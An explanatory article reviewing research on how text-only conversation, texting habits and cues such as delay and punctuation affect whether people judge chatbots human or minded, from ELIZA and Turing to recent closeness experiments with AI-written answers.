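# How Text-Messaging Habits Shape the Way People Attribute Minds to Chatbots

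## What does it mean to attribute a mind to a chatbot?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots in the same kind of window where they text friends, with a box to type in, messages that stack up the screen, often moving dots while a reply is on its way, and no face or voice. Psychologists call it mind attribution when people credit something with mental capacities, such as planning or feeling, and many users do this with chatbots to some degree. Much of the research, which comes from psychology, communication studies and computer science, concerns whether people judge their partner in a text conversation to be human and whether they judge it to have a mind.

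For example, a customer types into a shop's chat window late one evening that a birthday present has not arrived. A few seconds later a reply appears: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! Let me find out where it is." The customer writes back, "Thank you, that's really kind."

That thank-you could reflect three different reactions. The customer may think that a person in a call centre typed the apology, which is a judgment of humanness. The customer may think that the sender, whatever it is, understood the problem and felt sorry about it, which is a judgment of mind. Or the customer may have no view on either point and simply be giving the usual polite reply to an apology, which is a social response.

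The three often go together, but each also occurs alone. Politeness without belief is probably the most common case. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* notes that people thank Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and ask ChatGPT how it is today. Few of them would say that a person is listening. A long line of experiments known as "computers as social actors" found that people apply social habits to machines even when they know they are dealing with one, according to *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, a survey of ethical writing on humanlike chatbots by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026).

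People can believe that a chatbot has a mind without believing that it is human. Reinecke recounts a famous example in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was assigned to chat with the company's language model LaMDA to check it for discriminatory speech. He never mistook LaMDA for a person at a keyboard, but he came to think that it was sentient and that Google was denying it its rights as an employee. Milder versions of this belief are common. Reinecke cites a study in which 67% of participants attributed at least some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT.

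Cases where people judge a partner human but credit it with little mind are harder to find, because people normally assume that a human has a mind. The clearest case comes from outside chat. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, shows that survey respondents gave a man in a persistent vegetative state some capacity to feel but very little capacity to plan or act, though nobody doubted that he was human. Warmth is more easily separated from judgments of humanness and mind. For example, someone who answers a suspected scammer's text with an insult is quite sure that a human with plans sent it.

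These distinctions matter because researchers often observe one reaction and readers take it as evidence of another. In *How Do People Ascribe Humanness to Chatbots?*, Rapp, Boldi and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,060 real conversations with a customer-care chatbot to see whether users behaved as if it were a human or a machine. They said they were not trying to measure what users believed. The behaviour varied by degree and could shift within a single conversation. These findings are good evidence about social responses, but a user who writes full, courteous sentences to the chatbot may still know it is a machine.

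Questionnaires have a related problem, because a user who ticks "the chatbot understood me" may be reporting a belief or may only be speaking figuratively. Theriault and Young (2014) point out that people say a car or a clock has "a mind of its own" while understanding that it has no mental states. They connect this habit with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means making sense of a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

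### Agency and experience

Most people do not treat having a mind as a single property. The standard evidence is a web survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Respondents compared 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity or one personal judgment, and the respondent compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on it, using a five-point scale. The analysis covered 2,399 completed surveys and 18 capacities.

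The researchers then found two groups of capacities whose ratings rose and fell together from character to character. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear, pain and joy, formed a dimension they called experience, the capacity to feel. Seven others, including self-control, memory and planning, formed agency, the capacity to think and act. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

The items below come from the supporting material for Gray and colleagues' study, which gives the wording of each survey. A loading shows how closely the ratings of a capacity followed each dimension, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

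| Capacity | "Which character is more capable of…" | Loading on experience | Loading on agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | feeling afraid or fearful | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Pain | experiencing physical or emotional pain | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Consciousness | having experiences and being aware of things | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Thought | thinking | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Communication | conveying thoughts or feelings to others | 0.66 | 0.74 |
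| Planning | making plans and working toward a goal | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Self-control | exercising self-restraint over desires, emotions or impulses | 0.18 | 0.97 |

Thought and communication, in the middle rows, only narrowly count as agency, and they are the capacities a text conversation shows most directly. A chatbot that writes fluently about its feelings gives the reader some basis for judging it on both dimensions.

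A single scale running from less mind to more would have captured most of the variation in respondents' ratings, since experience accounted for 88% of it and agency for only 8%. The better argument for keeping both is that they correlate with different moral judgments. When respondents chose which of two characters deserved punishment for causing a death, their choices had a correlation of 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who credits one with agency will be more willing to blame it for bad advice, and a user who credits it with experience will feel worse about insulting it.

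Two features of the survey limit what we can learn from it about chatbots. Respondents only compared characters with one another, so someone who thinks that robots feel nothing and someone who thinks that they feel a little could have given identical answers. Also, Kismet, the only machine on the list, was nearly the opposite of a chatbot because it had a face and a voice but no language. The survey described it as communicating by gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles".

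### Why people see minds in things that are not human

Attributing a humanlike mind to a chatbot is a form of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. People anthropomorphize some things more than others. For example, the same person may plead with a printer but not with a toaster. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three causes to explain when people anthropomorphize.

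The first is elicited agent knowledge, meaning the knowledge of humans that people have available. People know more about being human than about being anything else, and they learn it early, so they use it to make sense of unfamiliar things. They do this more readily when the thing resembles a person. Eyes or a voice can be enough to prompt it, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me?*, an account of Epley's research.

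The next factor is effectance motivation, the need to understand and predict one's surroundings. Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a quick way to form expectations about it. People have many occasions to do this with chatbots, since even the engineers who build them often cannot explain a particular output. In-Mind describes treating an AI like a person as a strategy for coping with opaque systems.

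The third cause is the need for company, or sociality motivation. Someone who lacks human contact has more reason to find a companion in a pet, a gadget or a program. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014) illustrates this need and the need to predict by noting that people seek closeness with friends and watch enemies to anticipate them. Both require thinking about another's mind, though about a friend's feelings in one case and an enemy's plans in the other.

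Voice is one of the features that bring knowledge of humans to mind, so its absence from a text chat should weaken anthropomorphism. But language also brings that knowledge to mind. Reinecke argues that people treat the ability to communicate as a sign of agency from infancy, and that for babies it often counts for more than a physical likeness to familiar agents. A text chatbot has only fluent language, and the theory does not settle which effect is stronger. Researchers also disagree about what the theory covers. Rapp and colleagues report criticism from robotics that it leaves out gestures and verbal communication, whereas *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a more recent paper on robots, lists both gestures and voice among the things that elicit knowledge of humans.

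### Typed text in Turing's game and in ELIZA

Typed conversation entered this subject as a way to make a test fair. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. The interrogator cannot see or touch the players, and Turing wanted their answers typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that tone of voice could not help the interrogator. These conditions drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person, and Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh.

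Turing's imitation game uses a judgment about whether something seems human in place of a judgment about whether it has a mind. Turing acknowledged a very strong objection to this, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose the game because it does it so differently from a human. He replied only that the objection need not trouble us if a machine can play well. He therefore meant success in the game to count as evidence of thinking, without treating failure as evidence against it. Language models have since succeeded in versions of the game.

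Besides intellect, a typed channel such as the teleprinter conveys delays and mistakes, which an interrogator can read as signs of a human. In Turing's sample dialogue, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764, then answers 105621, which is too low by 100.

Sixteen years later, in *ELIZA* (1966), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program that people could actually talk to. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) stresses that he meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. The user typed a sentence on a remote typewriter. The program searched the sentence for a keyword, split it into pieces around that word and put some of the pieces into a reply template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could pick out "you" and "me", keep the words between them and print "What makes you think I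 hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

Weizenbaum had the best-known script, DOCTOR, imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can ask about ordinary things without seeming ignorant. When a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. The patient also credits the therapist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum wrote that the patient brings all of these assumptions to the conversation.

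People reacted to ELIZA in all three of the ways described above. Some subjects were "very hard to convince" that it was not human, according to the 1966 paper, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Others felt understood. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched the work for a long time and knew that she was typing to a machine, but after a few sentences she asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) took her request as evidence of the program's illusion of understanding.

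The story that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to his program is thin evidence that she attributed a mind to it. She may have wanted privacy from her employer whatever she thought of the program. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem of the kind one takes to a psychiatrist, to pretend that they were really talking to one, and on no account to leave the role, so he had asked for some of the personal material they typed. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's secretary*, compared archival versions of the famous printed conversation that begins with a young woman's complaint that men are all alike. They found signs that Weizenbaum had tidied it before publication and had probably drawn on several conversations. Later writers often treated the young woman and the secretary as the same person. By 1976 Weizenbaum was writing of "powerful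 delusional thinking in quite normal people", but the surviving record supports only the weaker claim that people, with some encouragement, responded personally to a very simple program through typed text.

### Three ways texting could matter

The text medium might change how people see a chatbot for at least three separate reasons. These are easy to confuse because any of them could lead a user to thank the chatbot.

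People bring expectations from texting to chatbots. Someone who has exchanged many thousands of messages with friends has learned what a quick reply or a pause suggests and how to answer an apology, and a chat window may call up these habits before the person has thought about who is there. If so, the effect should depend on a person's history with messaging and on how closely the window resembles a messaging app. The user's idea of the situation does seem to matter. Rapp and colleagues note that a user may treat a chat as a complaint form to fill in, and will then expect something different from it. Texting experience need not make a chatbot seem human, though, since a person whose texts from companies have mostly been automatic will expect another machine.

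A cue is any feature of a message or its delivery from which a reader infers something about the sender. Text removes cues, such as a face or a living voice, that would often show at once whether the sender is human. Without them, people should make more mistakes in both directions, taking some humans for machines and some machines for humans. This prediction concerns whether people think the sender is human, and has no direct bearing on whether they attribute a mind to something they already know is a program.

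Readers fill in what the text leaves out, such as a tone of voice, a motive or a personality. This extends Weizenbaum's point about the speaker's contribution from therapy to typed conversation in general. Filling in can raise or lower readers' opinion of the sender, depending on what they hope for or fear, and it can continue after they know that the sender is a machine.

ELIZA helps a little in telling these explanations apart. Its users in the 1960s were used to letters, telegrams and ordinary talk, but not texting, so carry-over from texting cannot explain how they behaved. Missing cues may explain why some subjects took the program for a human, but they cannot explain the behavior of the secretary, who knew it was a program.

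## What does text leave out, and how do people make up for it?

A typed apology lacks the pitch, pace and pauses of a spoken one, and the reader can't see the friend's face, as a listener usually can in person. *The Humanizing Voice* (Schroeder, Kardas and Epley, 2017) suggests that a rising pitch may convey enthusiasm and a pause may convey careful thought. Many researchers in the 1970s and 1980s concluded that, without these cues, people who communicated by text would treat one another rather coldly.

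The best-known argument for that conclusion is social presence theory, which Short, Williams and Christie published in 1976. Social presence is the sense, during mediated contact, that another social being is there. They argued that media differ in how much they transmit of facial expression, gaze, posture, dress and tone of voice, and that people who receive fewer of these cues pay less attention to the other person and send more impersonal messages. The theory came from research on teleconferencing. Other researchers soon applied it to computer-mediated communication, in which people communicate through digital channels such as email and chat, and rated its social presence as extremely low.

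Sproull and Kiesler (1986) were more interested in status. In a meeting, a junior employee can see who wears an expensive suit and who sits at the head of the table, and may keep quiet as a result. On a screen, these cues disappear. Sproull, Kiesler and their colleagues reported that people in text discussions swore and insulted each other more and were more self-absorbed, but also took part more equally.

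Both groups of researchers assumed that the medium itself caused these effects. If so, text should be impersonal for everyone who uses it, no matter how long they keep typing.

### Walther's reply

The communication researcher Joseph Walther disputed this in 1992 with social information processing theory. He assumed that people want to form impressions of one another and to get along, whatever medium they are using. When they can't use tone of voice or gesture, they put the same social information into the wording and timing of their messages. For example, someone who would have smiled at a colleague's suggestion types "oh that's clever, I hadn't thought of that". Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer-Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, explains that he expected the content and style of the language to convey more of this information than smiley faces, although many readers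 have taken the theory to be about smiley faces.

He also claimed that all this takes longer in text, because words alone convey only a fraction of what words, voice and face convey together. On this view, conversations in the early experiments were cold because the experiments ended too soon.

There were some reasons to suspect that early laboratory studies exaggerated the difference between text and face-to-face groups. Walther and Burgoon (1992), in *Relational Communication in Computer-Mediated Interaction*, note that laboratory sessions were often short and that typing is slow, so text groups exchanged fewer messages than groups that talked. In studies that gave text groups unlimited time, they exchanged about as many. Studies of people using text systems in everyday life also found more emotional content than the laboratory studies had. Most early studies had outsiders rate transcripts,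 which leave out any sneering and eye-rolling in a meeting, and this could have made the face-to-face groups look friendlier than they were.

Walther and Burgoon then ran the experiment for longer. They put 96 people into groups of three strangers and gave each group three tasks over several weeks. Some groups met in person, and the others used a computer conference in which members could read and write at different times. The text groups became more positive on several measures of how members related to one another, and ended up close to the groups who met in person. Two years later, Walther and two colleagues pooled the results of earlier experiments. *Online Pauses and Silence* (Kalman and Rafaeli, 2011) says this analysis showed that time limits could explain why meeting in person had seemed better.

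Walther, Loh and Granka (2005) tested whether people move social information into words when they communicate by text. They had pairs discuss a controversial issue, either in person or by live chat, after privately telling one member of each pair to be more or less friendly by any means they liked. The other member then rated that person's warmth. In person, the ratings depended mostly on voice and to a lesser extent on body movements, while word choice made no significant difference. In chat, words accounted for at least as much of the variation in ratings as voice and body movements had in person. This supports Walther's theory more directly than the 1992 experiment because it shows people using words in place of voice and body movements.

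People write differently when they know that nobody can hear them, so a transcript of speech is a poor substitute for a text conversation. Epley and Kruger (2005) led interviewers to expect a bright or a dull partner, or an outgoing or a shy one. The expectation faded when the interviewers heard their partner's voice but persisted when they read the answers in a chat window. But a researcher had transcribed those answers from what an interviewee said aloud to somebody else. When Walther, DeAndrea and Tong (2010) repeated the study with interviewees who typed for themselves, the interviewers rated their chat partners as more intelligent than their voice partners.

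Together these studies are strong evidence against the claim that text is impersonal by nature. Walther later argued, in his hyperpersonal model, that text can produce more closeness than meeting face to face. The part of his 1992 theory about time is less settled, as he concedes that it is unclear whether text is slow because each message carries less information or because people send messages only now and then. The groups in the 1992 experiment had weeks of work to do together, which gave them a reason to get along that a stranger in a one-off chat may not have.

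How close people feel in text also depends on what else they could be using. Walther and Bazarova (2008) compared groups who had chat, audio, video or a face-to-face meeting. Groups with only one medium felt equally close whichever it was. People felt more distant in chat when their group also had an audio link. Practice seems to matter too. In a survey of workers by D'Urso and Rains (2008), only experience with email and chat predicted how expressive people found them. This could partly be because people who find chat expressive use it more.

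### What practised texters notice

Readers draw conclusions from when a message arrives. Walther and Tidwell (1995) were the first to show this, by varying the time of day on emails and whether a reply came quickly or a day later. PsyBlog's *Frown and the Net Frowns With You* summarises the results. Work emails seemed more domineering when sent at night, and social emails when sent during the day. Quick daytime replies to work emails seemed the most affectionate. Readers therefore interpret a time stamp according to what the message is about.

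Readers need some idea of what is normal to judge whether a reply is late. *Pauses and Response Latencies* (Kalman, Ravid and colleagues, 2006) analysed more than 150,000 replies in three collections of online messages, including company email and university course discussions. In each collection, at least 70% of replies came within the average delay, and at most 4% took more than ten times that long. The researchers suggested treating any delay beyond ten times the average as silence. For the company email, where most people answered within a day, that threshold was about 12 days.

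Kalman and Rafaeli tested how such a silence affects a person's reputation. They asked 55 MBA students in Israel to imagine that they had interviewed a salesman named Rafi and then emailed him a simple question about a previous job. Rafi answered after a day, after two weeks, or not at all within a month. Among students who had a definite opinion, 57% would recommend him if he answered after a day and 19% if he didn't answer. The delay mattered mainly when Rafi had made a good impression at the interview. If he had made a bad one, his silence did not surprise the students.

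The experiment was small, and the students only imagined the situation. In his reply, Rafi warmly praised the office and said he hoped to work there, so the students who got no reply also missed a reason to like him. Kalman and Rafaeli acknowledge that the silent version had one fewer email, but doubt that this made much difference, because the students often judged a two-week delay about as harshly as silence.

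Punctuation is a smaller cue, and people read it differently in texts than on paper. In *Texting insincerely*, Gunraj, Drumm-Hewitt and colleagues (2016) showed people short exchanges that ended in a reply with or without a full stop. The 126 participants were all undergraduates, and the replies were single words such as "Okay" and "Yup", according to Feeney (2015). Participants rated replies with a full stop as less sincere in text messages, but the full stop made no difference in handwritten notes. *Text messages that end in a period seen as less sincere* (2015) reports that, in follow-up work, an exclamation mark made a text seem more sincere. Dolan (2017) reports that the same laboratory ran three more experiments with 137 participants and again found that a full stop made one-word texts seem more negative.

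The usual explanation is that a texter does not need a full stop at the end of a message, because pressing "send" already ends it. A reader who sees one therefore looks for another reason for it. In a message with several sentences, full stops are needed to separate the sentences, and readers treat them as ordinary punctuation.

Poirier, Cook and Klin (2025), in *Read. This. Slowly*, extended this work to two other habits. In one experiment, 80 students rated how frustrated or disgusted a texter was on a seven-point scale. Messages such as "No just go" averaged 5.13, and those with a full stop after each word averaged 5.45. In another, 60 students rated messages that arrived whole or as a burst of separate one-word texts. The bursts averaged 5.89 and the whole messages 5.65. Putting each word on its own line within a single message had no effect, so the bursts did not seem more emotional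 merely because they took up more of the screen.

These differences are small. All the messages were already angry, frustrated or disgusted, so the experiments do not show how people read a cheerful burst, such as "omg" followed by "guess what" and "I got it". The participants also read invented exchanges between friends, not messages from people they knew. Celia Klin, who worked on all of these punctuation studies, has called for experiments that come closer to real texting, according to Binghamton University.

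Emoji grew out of an attempt to replace a cue that text leaves out. In 1982 the computer scientist Scott Fahlman noticed that readers of a university message board kept missing sarcasm and posting long, angry replies. His solution, described in the textbook chapter *Interpersonal Communication in Mediated Contexts*, was to mark jokes with a sideways smile made of a colon, a hyphen and a bracket. Later experiments found that a smile makes a positive message seem more positive, but a frown does not make a negative message seem more negative. *“I get u”. People correctly interpret the tone of text messages* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) reviews those experiments and adds a study of 347 real replies from friends. Only 28% of the replies contained an emoji, and the recipients did not rate these as significantly more positive than the rest.

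Texters notice how much trouble someone took over a message, but they must also have learned what particular signs mean. David Fang and colleagues found that people who write "rly" for "really" seem less sincere and get less effort in return, as the British Psychological Society's *‘omg rly’* reports. Effort alone can't explain why readers mark down a full stop, since typing one takes extra effort.

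### How well do readers judge tone?

Writers expect these cues to work better than they do. Kruger, Epley, Parker and Ng (2005), in *Egocentrism over E-Mail*, had students send one another statements that were either serious or sarcastic. The senders predicted that readers would identify the tone correctly about 78% of the time. Readers were right about 56% of the time, and chance would have given 50%. Senders who recorded the statements aloud predicted about the same accuracy, and their listeners were right about 73% of the time.

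Kruger and colleagues attributed the gap to egocentrism. Writers hear the intended tone in their heads as they type and forget that the reader cannot. In another of their experiments, students who emailed jokes greatly overestimated how funny the recipient would find them. Knowing the sender may not help much. Riordan and Trichtinger found in three studies that people were poor at judging the emotional tone of emails from both friends and strangers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*.

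Pollmann and Roos reached a more optimistic conclusion by studying real messages. They asked participants to find a text conversation in which they had invited a friend to do something, and to rate how positive the friend's reply had seemed. They then asked the friend how positive the reply was meant to be. In the 171 pairs where both answered, the friends' ratings averaged 7.39 out of 9 and the participants' averaged 7.25. An average difference of more than half a point in either direction was unlikely. A second study, of work or university emails between 61 pairs, gave similar results.

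However, the averages could match even if readers misjudged individual messages, because reading some as too warm and others as too cold would cancel out. The correlation between intended and perceived tone was only 0.33, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly together. This may be partly because most of the replies were friendly, so their tone varied little. The study is good evidence that friends do not generally read texts as colder than the senders intended, but weaker evidence that they can tell how warm a particular text is.

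The results from Kruger and colleagues are compatible with this, because sarcasm is unusually hard to convey in text. Sarcastic writers don't mean what their words literally say, and they rely on tone to show what they do mean. A friend who accepts an invitation with "yes!! see you at 8" can be understood without tone of voice.

Readers also interpret messages using knowledge that isn't in the text. Pollmann and Roos describe a study in which people supplied work emails they had found negative, and outsiders rated the same emails as less negative. One email said that all staff would have to work at least two Sundays a month, which looks routine unless the reader knows that the recipient was a churchgoer.

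### What "ok" means after three hours

Suppose a woman texts a friend at noon, "Can we move dinner to Saturday? So sorry!" The friend usually replies within about five minutes and leaves off the final full stop. The table shows what an experienced texter might infer from four possible replies. It is an illustration that combines separate findings about delay and punctuation, not the result of an experiment.

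| Reply | After ten seconds | After three hours |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | The friend had the phone in hand and does not mind. The reply is short because it was quick. | The friend was busy, or had to think about it. Nothing in the wording suggests annoyance. |
| "ok." | The friend answered promptly but may be annoyed. The speed and the full stop point in different directions. | The friend is probably annoyed. There was plenty of time to write something kinder. |

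The three-hour delay is informative only because the woman knows her friend's habits. Three hours is 36 times the friend's usual five minutes, well past the point where Kalman and colleagues would call it silence. If the friend usually took an hour, three hours would be normal. Similarly, "ok." means very little from an uncle who punctuates everything.

Even practised texters can misread a message. Pollmann and Roos quote an exchange in which someone replied "K." and the other person asked whether they were mad. The sender was not, and had to ask why anyone would think so. With a friend, asking soon clears things up, and the reader learns something about how that friend texts. With a stranger or a chatbot, the reader has no such history and can only compare the reply with how other people usually text.

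## Can the closeness that text creates between people arise with a chatbot?

Two strangers who only text have very little to judge each other by, yet they sometimes feel closer than they would have after meeting in person. Walther (1996), in *Computer-Mediated Communication*, tried to explain this with his hyperpersonal model. The model goes further than his earlier theory, which held that text only catches up with face-to-face contact.

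Suppose two students, Nell and Tom, will share a flat in September and text each other over the summer. Nell mentions her half-marathon and leaves out the row with her last landlord, which Walther calls selective self-presentation. Tom can't see her blush or hear her interrupt, so he learns little that she didn't choose to tell him. Because he liked her first few messages, he guesses favourably about what she leaves out, which is called idealisation. He may assume she is tidy, or that she is like an old friend who also ran.

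The channel helps both Tom and Nell choose their words carefully. Each can take an hour over a reply and delete a clumsy sentence before sending it, and neither has to think about posture or eye contact while writing. Feedback then strengthens these effects. Tom thinks Nell is funny, so he writes to her the way people write to someone funny, and she makes more jokes than usual. Her jokes confirm his opinion of her, and his replies encourage her to see herself as funny too.

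Walther borrowed the idea of feedback from a 1977 experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid. Before a telephone call, each man saw a photograph of an attractive or an unattractive woman and mistakenly believed that she was the person on the line. Raters who later listened to the recordings judged the women's personalities differently depending on which photograph the man had seen.

### How well the model works between people

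Some parts of the model have good support when researchers test them separately. In a 2007 experiment, Walther had students write to someone they believed was a prestigious professor, a fellow student or a high school student. They generally edited their messages more when the partner was more desirable, and raters found the more heavily edited messages more affectionate. However, male students edited more for a lonely high school boy than for a male professor or a male student, possibly because they expected an awkward conversation and tried to prevent it.

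Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock (2011) studied how people respond to self-disclosure, the sharing of private information about oneself. Participants talked, by chat or face to face, with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Some partners disclosed private information, and others revealed nothing personal. People who received the disclosures by chat felt more intimacy than people who received them in person. They were also more likely to think the partner had opened up because of something in their relationship, and this interpretation accounted for the difference in intimacy.

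The evidence that text produces more closeness overall is weaker. Scott and Fullwood (2020), in *Does recent research evidence support the hyperpersonal model of online impression management?*, cite two analyses that pooled earlier studies of self-disclosure. One found no difference between online and face-to-face communication, while the other found more self-disclosure face to face, and more by video than by text. Many of the people in the second analysis already knew each other and communicated through several media, so it is a poor guide to strangers who only text.

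Experiments with strangers have had mixed results. In some, people who did a getting-to-know-you exercise by text enjoyed it less and felt less close than people who did it in person. Sprecher gave pairs two conversations and found that those who began by text liked each other less than other pairs did after the first, but about as much after the second, which was by video. But Antheunis, Schouten and Walther (2019) found that pairs who first met by text were more attracted to each other in person than pairs who first met by video. Reviewers also disagree about what one 2007 experiment found. Scott and Fullwood cite it as evidence that people disclose more in text alone, while Walther reports that they disclosed more when they could also see each other.

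Few researchers have tested the whole cycle. Walther acknowledged in 2012 that feedback had received little attention. By then, he and his colleagues had tested it once, in a study where students answered questions as if they were extraverts or introverts. Students who received feedback confirming the performance later described themselves in more extreme terms than those who received none.

Scott and Fullwood add that the model applies best when nobody else supplies information about the sender. On social media, a friend's comment can undo a flattering self-description. No third party comments in a chatbot conversation, so in this respect it is closer to the text-only internet of 1996 than most social media are. But users usually know one important fact from outside the conversation, that their partner is a machine.

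Not all of the model applies to chatbots. Selective presentation does, although someone other than the sender does much of the selecting. Editing and delay matter only on the user's side. Users probably idealise less when they know they are talking to an AI. The feedback loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is only indirect.

### What replaces a sender who wants to be liked

Nell leaves out the landlord because she wants Tom to like her. People also choose how a chatbot comes across, although it has no past to leave out. Its developer shapes the tone in training, and a business or a user can add a persona prompt, which tells the language model to write as a particular kind of person. Researchers can also adjust warmth directly. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) added or subtracted a learned adjustment inside the language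 model Llama-3.1-70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and keen on a relationship. In a check with 297 people, the versions came across as evenly spaced and the writing stayed coherent.

The best evidence on whether such text makes people feel close comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026). The paper reports two studies of 492 students, mostly recruited through German universities, with hypotheses and main analyses registered in advance. The students completed a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a set of questions designed to make strangers feel close quickly. For each of eight questions, a student wrote an answer and then read their partner's. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk" about matters such as one's most treasured memory.

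No partner answered live, because the researchers had collected all the answers beforehand. Six sets came from students who had answered the questions in a laboratory. The other six came from PaLM 2, a language model that Google has since replaced. A one-sentence prompt told it to invent six typical 25-year-old students and answer as them. At the end, participants showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely related to heavily overlapping.

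In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. Human and AI answers created about equal closeness overall, although Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that human answers would create more, especially in deep talk. The AI answers created more closeness in deep talk. The human answers created more in small talk, but that difference was not statistically significant. The table gives the average closeness ratings, including those from the second study, in which some participants were told that their partner was an AI. The averages in the last row are calculated from the overall figures that Kleinert and colleagues published.

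| What participants believed | Type of questions | Answers written by humans | Answers written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Partner is human | Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Partner is an AI | Deep talk | about 3.7 | about 3.7 |

The AI's lead in deep talk was modest, at 0.63 points on the nine-point scale. It accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings, with a margin of error from zero to almost 10%. The AI also led partly because the human writers' deep answers produced less closeness than their small talk. These writers sat in a room with nine other people and knew that one of them would read what they wrote, so they lacked the distance that, according to Walther, helps people open up in text.

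Kleinert and colleagues think the AI answers worked better because they contained more self-disclosure. They measured this as the share of words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI and human answers were about the same length, but the AI answers scored 38.0 on average and the human answers 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners whose answers scored higher, with a correlation of 0.24. Participants also disclosed slightly more about themselves when the answers came from the AI.

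This explanation is reasonable but far from proven. The comparison rests on only 12 sets of answers, and the AI sets scored higher than the human ones with little overlap, so any other difference in the AI's writing, such as tidier stories or a more cheerful tone, would also have been correlated with greater closeness. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants' own disclosure, which should also matter according to the theory, was not significantly related to how close they felt.

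Disclosure by a machine has not always helped in other studies. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (2026) reviews some in which a chatbot's disclosures encouraged users to share deeper thoughts, and another in which deep disclosures from both sides did not produce intimacy. One possible reason is that readers find some disclosures absurd when they know a chatbot wrote them. A chatbot's treasured childhood memory is obviously invented, whereas participants in Kleinert's first study had no reason to doubt the disclosures they read.

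### Do users still idealise a partner they know is an AI?

Tom can imagine that Nell is tidy because that might be true. Someone who knows that their partner is a program can make fewer flattering guesses about it, and cannot easily conclude that it confided in them because of who they are. If idealisation helps create closeness, knowing that the partner is an AI should make people feel less close to it.

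Kleinert's second study tested this with deep talk only. It reused the two deep-talk groups from the first study, who believed their partner was human, and added 170 people who believed their partner was an AI. Half of the added people were actually reading human answers. Closeness averaged 4.17 among people who believed their partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. The label accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in closeness ratings, a small effect.

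More than half of the final 0.45-point gap already existed when participants rated closeness after three warm-up questions about name, home and studies, before the personal questions began. Over the next quarter of an hour, average ratings rose by 1.21 points among people who believed their partner was human and still rose by 1.03 among those who believed it was an AI. The label therefore seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed its growth.

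The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". On average, the AI's lead in deep talk did vanish among people who thought they were dealing with an AI. However, the lead did not differ significantly between the two labels (p = 0.155), so chance could explain the pattern. The data are better evidence that an AI label lowers closeness in general than that it cancels a particular advantage of AI writing.

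The older experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) found no effect of the label. As Ho explains in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, participants talked online about either their feelings about a problem or their schedule for the day. Some believed their partner was a chatbot and others believed it was a person. The partner was always a person, because chatbots at the time could not respond well enough to emotional conversation. People who talked about their feelings felt better, more understood and warmer towards their partner than people who described their schedule, and they benefited equally whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person.

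The two results may be less contradictory than they look. Ho's experiment had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or about 50 for each label. An experiment of that size would usually miss an effect as small as the one Kleinert and colleagues found. Ho's participants also had a partner who read and replied to their messages, while Kleinert's participants received answers that could not refer to anything they had written.

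Live replies can also create closeness. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a well-known theory that intimacy grows when someone reveals something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. If good responses have this effect whoever sends them, they could make up for a discouraging label. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports experiments that fit this theory. Warm and empathetic replies from a chatbot made people feel closer to it, mainly because they felt understood. Users could therefore become close to a chatbot without idealising it, and measuring closeness alone cannot show whether it came from feeling understood or from idealisation.

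### Who benefits from editing and delay

Delay gives a human writer time to find a better phrase, but a chatbot can produce a polished paragraph within seconds and has no nervousness to hide. In Kleinert's studies, the researchers instead used delays to make participants believe someone was still typing. They made participants wait between 3 and 10 seconds after five of the eight answers.

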